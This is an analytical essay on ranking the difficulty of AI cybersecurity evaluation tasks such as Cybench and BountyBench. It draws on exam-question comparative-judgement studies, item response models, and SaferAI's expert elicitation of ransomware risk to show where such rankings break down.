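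Ofqual then had 3,865 pupils sit one paper each, assigned at random within classes. Across the questions that both groups had seen, the judges' scale correlated at 0.66 with the difficulty that pupils experienced. Correcting for measurement error raised the correlation to 0.76, which Ofqual considered surprisingly good.

In a set of 40 tasks, a correlation of 0.76 would leave about 175 of the 780 pairs in the wrong order, however many comparisons the judges made. A reader going by an SSR of 0.88 would expect only about 90.

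The judges misplaced "3 + 2 × (3 − 1)" more than any other question. They put it near the bottom of their scale, but pupils found it fairly hard. Someone who works from left to right after working out the bracket gets 10 instead of 7, a mistake that a PhD student may not think of. The question the judges rated hardest asked how high a thrown ball rises. Ofqual suggests that they rated it so high because they would have used calculus, which pupils don't need for it. Security experts could make the same kinds of error by imagining how they would solve a task themselves.

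The pupils' results were not a perfect standard either. The papers included material the pupils hadn't been taught, and the pupils left questions worth 15% to 28% of the marks blank, depending on the paper. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from the pupils' poor preparation or low motivation.

### Why some studies look much better than others

Benton (2020), in *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining?*, compared the same judges' scale with live results from six older mathematics exam papers. Each paper had 22 to 39 questions, close to the size of a task battery, and more than 5,000 candidates. Within a paper, the correlation between judged and actual difficulty was only 0.26 to 0.57. At those correlations, a ranking of 40 tasks would have between 240 and 325 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 390 for guessing.

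Benton also calculated how well a few candidates' marks would have predicted the difficulty of each question. In most exam papers, the judges' scale was about as informative as the marks of one randomly chosen candidate, and the marks of five candidates were almost always more informative than the scale.

Attali, Saldivia and colleagues (2014) were more optimistic in *Estimating Item Difficulty With Comparative Judgments*. They argued that earlier studies had disappointing results because experts rated each question separately. Their judges instead ranked mathematics questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, in sets of seven. Benton reports a median correlation of 0.79 between the judges' rankings and actual difficulty across 825 sets, each ranked by one judge. Attali and colleagues found little difference between judges or between areas of mathematics.

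Much of the difference between the studies' results comes from how widely their questions varied in difficulty. A set that runs from simple addition to a hard proof is easy to rank. The table gives Benton's figures for six sets of questions. The spread is the standard deviation of the questions' average scores. The error is roughly how far a prediction based on the experts' judgements would miss a question's average score. Both are in percentage points.

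| Questions | Spread | Correlation | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School admissions arithmetic | 25.1 | 0.84 | 13.7 |
| SAT mathematics, sets of seven | 28.2 | 0.79 | 18.9 |
| GCSE biology | 23.4 | 0.50 | 20.3 |
| AS-level mathematics | 19.2 | 0.49 | 16.8 |
| Administration, multiple choice | 22.4 | 0.34 | 21.4 |
| Road haulage and passenger transport, multiple choice | 16.9 | 0.18 | 16.9 |

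The road haulage study has the lowest correlation, but its error is smaller than that of the SAT study. Benton concludes that experts' predictions are about equally poor in most studies. He was concerned with setting a pass mark, and error is the right measure for that. For ranking, the correlation matters more, and it depends on the battery. An evaluator whose tasks take from minutes to days can hope for a correlation near 0.8. With 40 similar exploits, an evaluator should expect a correlation closer to those in the lower rows.

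Training may not help much. Bejar gave experts extended training in predicting the difficulty of questions on a test of written English, but their predictions still weren't very accurate, and they couldn't identify what made questions hard. The choice of judges may matter slightly more. In pilots for *A level and AS mathematics*, a later Ofqual study, teachers seemed to do slightly better than PhD students. For security tasks, the closest equivalents to teachers may be people who train beginners or run hacking competitions, because they have watched others get stuck.

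No comparable test seems to exist for expert comparisons of AI evaluation tasks. An evaluator could run a small one by timing people on some of the tasks, but ten tasks would give an imprecise result. If the experts' order correlated at 0.66 with the measured times, the 95% interval would run from 0.05 to 0.91 with ten tasks and from 0.31 to 0.85 with 20. Having three people attempt each of 20 tasks, at an average of two hours per attempt, would take 120 hours, about twice as long as having ten experts rank the whole battery.

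### What first solve time measures

The experts' order could be checked against Cybench's first solve times, but Murray and colleagues expect those times to be noisy. The times count tedium as difficulty, and they come only from the fastest team, so they may be a poor guide to how long an average team would take. Experts in the pilot added that some tasks depend on a small piece of specialised knowledge. One expert doubted that first solve time was a good guide to the difficulty of Unbreakable. Another thought Unbreakable was not much harder than Network Tools, although its first solve time is three times as long.

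The fastest time also depends on how many teams tried. Suppose teams' solve times for a task follow a lognormal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 in the natural logarithm of time. The fastest of 500 teams would then typically take about a third as long as the fastest of 20 on the same task. Cybench draws on four competitions, so fastest times from different competitions may not be comparable if the numbers of entrants differed.

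A median time would be a better measure, but it would also need to account for teams that gave up. If only the strongest teams finish a hard task, the median among finishers makes the task look easier than it is. The share of teams that solved each task avoids this problem, as long as most teams attempted it.

### Tasks solved out of order

SaferAI's use of a ranked list assumes that an AI that solves one task can also solve every easier one. A set of tasks with this property is called a Guttman scale, after Louis Guttman. *Subject difficulty* uses his work to define what it means for one exam question to be harder than another.

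Cybench came close to this pattern in early tests. Murray and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation of five models by the UK's AI Security Institute. Every model reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 tasks with first solve times of up to 32 minutes. The models solved only a few of the tasks with longer first solve times, and less reliably.

BountyBench does not fit the pattern. The Codex agent solved the tasks at positions 2, 4, 25, 30 and 36 on the list of 40 published tasks. Pairing each of these with each of the 35 tasks it failed gives 175 pairs. In 82 of them, or 47%, SaferAI ranked the solved task as harder. A random order would give 50% on average.

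Some reversals are normal even when the order is right, because an agent sometimes fails a task it usually solves. If the tasks' difficulty for AI systems had a spread of 1.5 logits and SaferAI had ranked them perfectly, about one pair in six would be reversed. With only five solved tasks, luck could easily move that figure by 20 percentage points. Even so, a reversal rate of 47% is no evidence that the ranking predicts which tasks this agent can solve.

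SaferAI's method of adding up ranks hides the problem. On a true Guttman scale, an agent that solves five tasks has solved the five easiest, so its limit is task 5. The real agent solved two of the 14 easiest tasks and three much harder ones. Adding up the ranks puts its limit at task 14, so the risk estimate describes an AI that can solve all 14 of the easiest tasks. Showing experts the tasks the agent solved and asking them about that agent would be more accurate, but they would have to repeat the exercise for each new system.

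The estimates from SaferAI's simulated experts are another hint that the order may be wrong. These experts were language models, and they sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI that could solve a task ranked as harder. Murray and colleagues suggest that each task's relevance to the attack may have influenced the estimates, but also that the models' judgements of difficulty may have been more accurate than the ranking.

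### Inferring difficulty from AI systems' results

If the question is what AI systems find hard, an evaluator can work out the order from their results without asking experts. BRIDGE, the method that Liu and colleagues used to estimate human completion times, places AI systems and tasks on one scale. The probability that a system solves a task is:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

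Here θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is the task's discrimination, or how sharply success depends on ability. A system whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If every task has the same discrimination, this is the Rasch model. It has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with each attempt treated as a contest between a system and a task.

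When discrimination varies, which of two tasks is harder can depend on the system. Suppose task A has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 0.5, perhaps because success depends partly on luck, and task B has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2.

| System | Solves task A | Solves task B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak (ability −1) | 38% | 5% |
| Strong (ability 2) | 73% | 95% |

Task B is harder for the weak system, but task A is harder for the strong one. Sorting the tasks by b puts B above A, which is wrong for the strong system.

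The model doesn't require every system to attempt every task. Liu and colleagues had results for 51% of the possible system-task pairs. If every system has attempted every task, an evaluator can get a good first order just by counting how many systems solved each task.

Using systems' results can save a lot of expert work. If systems differ in ability about as much as tasks differ in difficulty, results from 20 systems measure a task's difficulty about as precisely as 20 expert comparisons, without anyone having to read a brief. In practice, 20 systems will provide less information than that, because related systems probably fail on many of the same tasks.

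The method fails for tasks that no system solves, which may be the tasks that matter most for a safety evaluation. The best estimate of such a task's difficulty is infinite, as it is for a task that wins all its comparisons. A penalty can keep the estimate finite, but two tasks that the same systems failed have identical records, so the data can't show which is harder. The same is true of tasks that every system solves. Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench tasks that none of their models solved, because the difficulty estimates would have been unreliable.

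At the easy end, results from older and weaker systems can separate tasks that all current systems solve. At the hard end, the evaluator can give credit for partial success. Liu and colleagues split each machine-learning competition into three tasks: making a valid submission, beating the median entry and winning a medal. An exploit could be split into finding the flaw, triggering it and taking control of the system. Repeated attempts also help, since a task that systems solve once in 50 tries is probably easier than one they never solve. The evaluator has to keep the counts for this to work, whereas Liu and colleagues reduced METR's repeated trials to a single pass or fail for each system and task.

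Experts can then concentrate on the unsolved tasks. If AI systems have solved 30 of the 40 tasks, comparing each of the other ten 20 times takes 100 judgements. Ten experts would need about 16 hours in total, including reading, compared with about 63 hours to compare all 40 tasks 20 times each. But the ten hardest tasks would be closer together in difficulty than the full set, so their order would be less reliable.

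An order inferred from AI results may not match the order for people. BRIDGE's close fit to human times depends on the wide range of difficulty in METR's tasks. If the same relationship and scatter held in a set of tasks with half that spread, difficulty would explain only about 52% of the variance in human times, instead of 81%. Liu and colleagues tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that people had sorted into four bands by estimated time, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. They report that the times inferred from AI results aligned well with those bands. This suggests that AI difficulty is related to rough human estimates, but nobody had timed people on the problems.

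The order may also change with new systems. Every current agent may fail a task that needs a long chain of simple steps, but the task may become easy once agents can keep track of longer work. Evaluators therefore need to refit the scale as results come in and keep the expert ranking for comparison.

### Risk has no answer key

An evaluator can check a difficulty ranking by having people or AI systems attempt the tasks, but a ranking of risk is about events that mostly haven't happened. Nobody can observe how many more ransomware attacks would succeed if criminals had an AI that could solve Frog WAF and nothing harder.

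In SaferAI's ransomware study, experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, varied more as the reference task got harder, but their estimates of probabilities didn't. Murray and colleagues think the growing spread partly reflects real uncertainty about what solving advanced tasks means for attacks. They also note that probabilities can't exceed 1, which limits how far the estimates can spread.

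Experts may seem to disagree more about harder tasks partly because their estimates for those tasks are larger. If two experts expect 20 and 40 attackers for one task and 200 and 400 for a harder one, the gap grows from 20 to 200, although the ratio is the same. Comparing the logarithms of the estimates would show whether experts also disagree more in relative terms.

In the earlier pilot, the four experts whose estimates appear in the first section gave final probabilities ranging from 25.5% to 28% for the easiest task and from 38% to 70% for the hardest. All the experts started from the same baseline of 25%, so they had little room to disagree about a task they thought would barely help. Despite this spread, they ranked the tasks almost identically, which suggests that an order of risk can be more stable than the estimates behind it. A fairer test would show the tasks in random order instead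 of by first solve time.

### What discussion can repair

The protocol SaferAI followed in both studies uses discussion to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and doesn't aim for consensus. Discussion can correct misunderstandings. In the pilot, one expert first put the attackers' chance of success on the easiest task at 75%, while everyone else put it between 25% and 35%. After the discussion, that expert lowered the estimate to 30%.

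Discussion is less useful when people disagree about how the world works. The pilot's experts talked in two separate groups. One concluded that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI that solves hard puzzles would help them a great deal. The other concluded that real malware development is much messier than a competition task, so the same AI would help only a little.

The estimates for Network Tools, made by all seven experts, show the effect.

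| | Before discussion | After discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range in the first group | 35–55% | 35–45% |
| Range in the second group | 25–30% | 27–28% |
| Gap between the groups' averages | 15.6 points | 13.8 points |

Discussion at least halved the range of answers within each group but barely changed the gap between the groups. An evaluator who had run only one group would have seen the experts converge, with no sign that another group would settle on a different answer, so running two groups is a useful check. Analysts should also keep the first-round answers, because answers given after a discussion are not independent.

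Some disagreements come from gaps in the scenario. The pilot's experts asked how well defended the target was, how skilled the criminals were at using AI and how much time they had. They also asked whether the AI could solve the task once or every time. The evaluator can answer all these questions in the brief. Murray and colleagues also recommended more detailed scenarios.

Experts' stated confidence is a poor substitute for known correct answers. For each expert in the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues correlated the width of the expert's uncertainty ranges with the distance of their best guesses from the group average. Experts who gave wider ranges when their guesses were further from the average would have a high correlation. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. Giving more weight to confident experts could therefore reward overconfidence.

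An evaluator can still look for answers that don't make sense. One expert in that study gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI, and another gave the same estimate for all five tasks. Either answer might be deliberate, so asking the expert is better than deleting the answer.

Researchers can measure parts of a risk estimate. In an uplift study, they give some participants access to an AI, withhold it from others, and compare how well the two groups do at one step of an attack. Murray and colleagues recommend such studies because experts then have to infer less from test results. A few measured steps could anchor a risk ranking as timed tasks anchor a difficulty ranking, though they wouldn't show how many criminals would attempt the attack.

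### When one order is the wrong model

One of Ofqual's judges wrote that comparing questions becomes hard "once one recognises that there are a bunch of different scales of difficulty". The judges mentioned the time a question takes, the number of steps, the knowledge required and the need for a proof, among other things. Averaging over many judges combines these scales into a single order, but that order may not match how difficult any particular solver finds the questions.

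Suppose task P needs advanced cryptography and basic web security, task Q needs the reverse, and task R needs both at an advanced level. A system good only at cryptography solves P and fails Q, and one good only at web security does the opposite. R is harder than both for everyone, but P and Q have no fixed order. Asking more experts would only show how many of them have each background.

Cryptographers and web specialists may each rate the other field's tasks as hard because they would personally struggle with them. An evaluator should rule out this explanation before concluding from their disagreement that the tasks need different skills. Asking experts how long a competent specialist in the relevant field would need removes much of the disagreement.

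If the disagreement remains, the evaluator can fit a separate scale for each group of specialists and correlate the two. If each scale has a reliability of 0.8 and the groups have the same idea of difficulty, the scales should correlate at about 0.8. An observed correlation of 0.5 would imply a true correlation of about 0.63 (0.5/0.8), low enough to make a single order misleading.

The evaluator can then report a partial order, which ranks one task above another only if the first is harder on both scales. This order ranks more pairs of tasks when the scales agree more closely.

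| True correlation between the scales | Pairs with the same order on both, of 780 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 390 |
| 0.5 | 520 |
| 0.8 | 620 |

Some of the remaining pairs will be close on at least one scale, so noise may explain why their order differs. For the others, the answer depends on the skill. A tiered list can show this if the evaluator puts a task in the top tier only when both groups rank it there, and marks the tasks that only one group considers hard.

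If risk estimates use two scales with five reference tasks each, experts have to consider 25 combinations of cryptography and web ability instead of five. SaferAI avoids this by tying each risk factor to one benchmark, generally Cybench for factors that involve cryptography or creative use of tools, and BountyBench for those that involve exploiting production software. Each factor still needs only five estimates, but the experts can't say how the two kinds of ability might combine within a single step of an attack.
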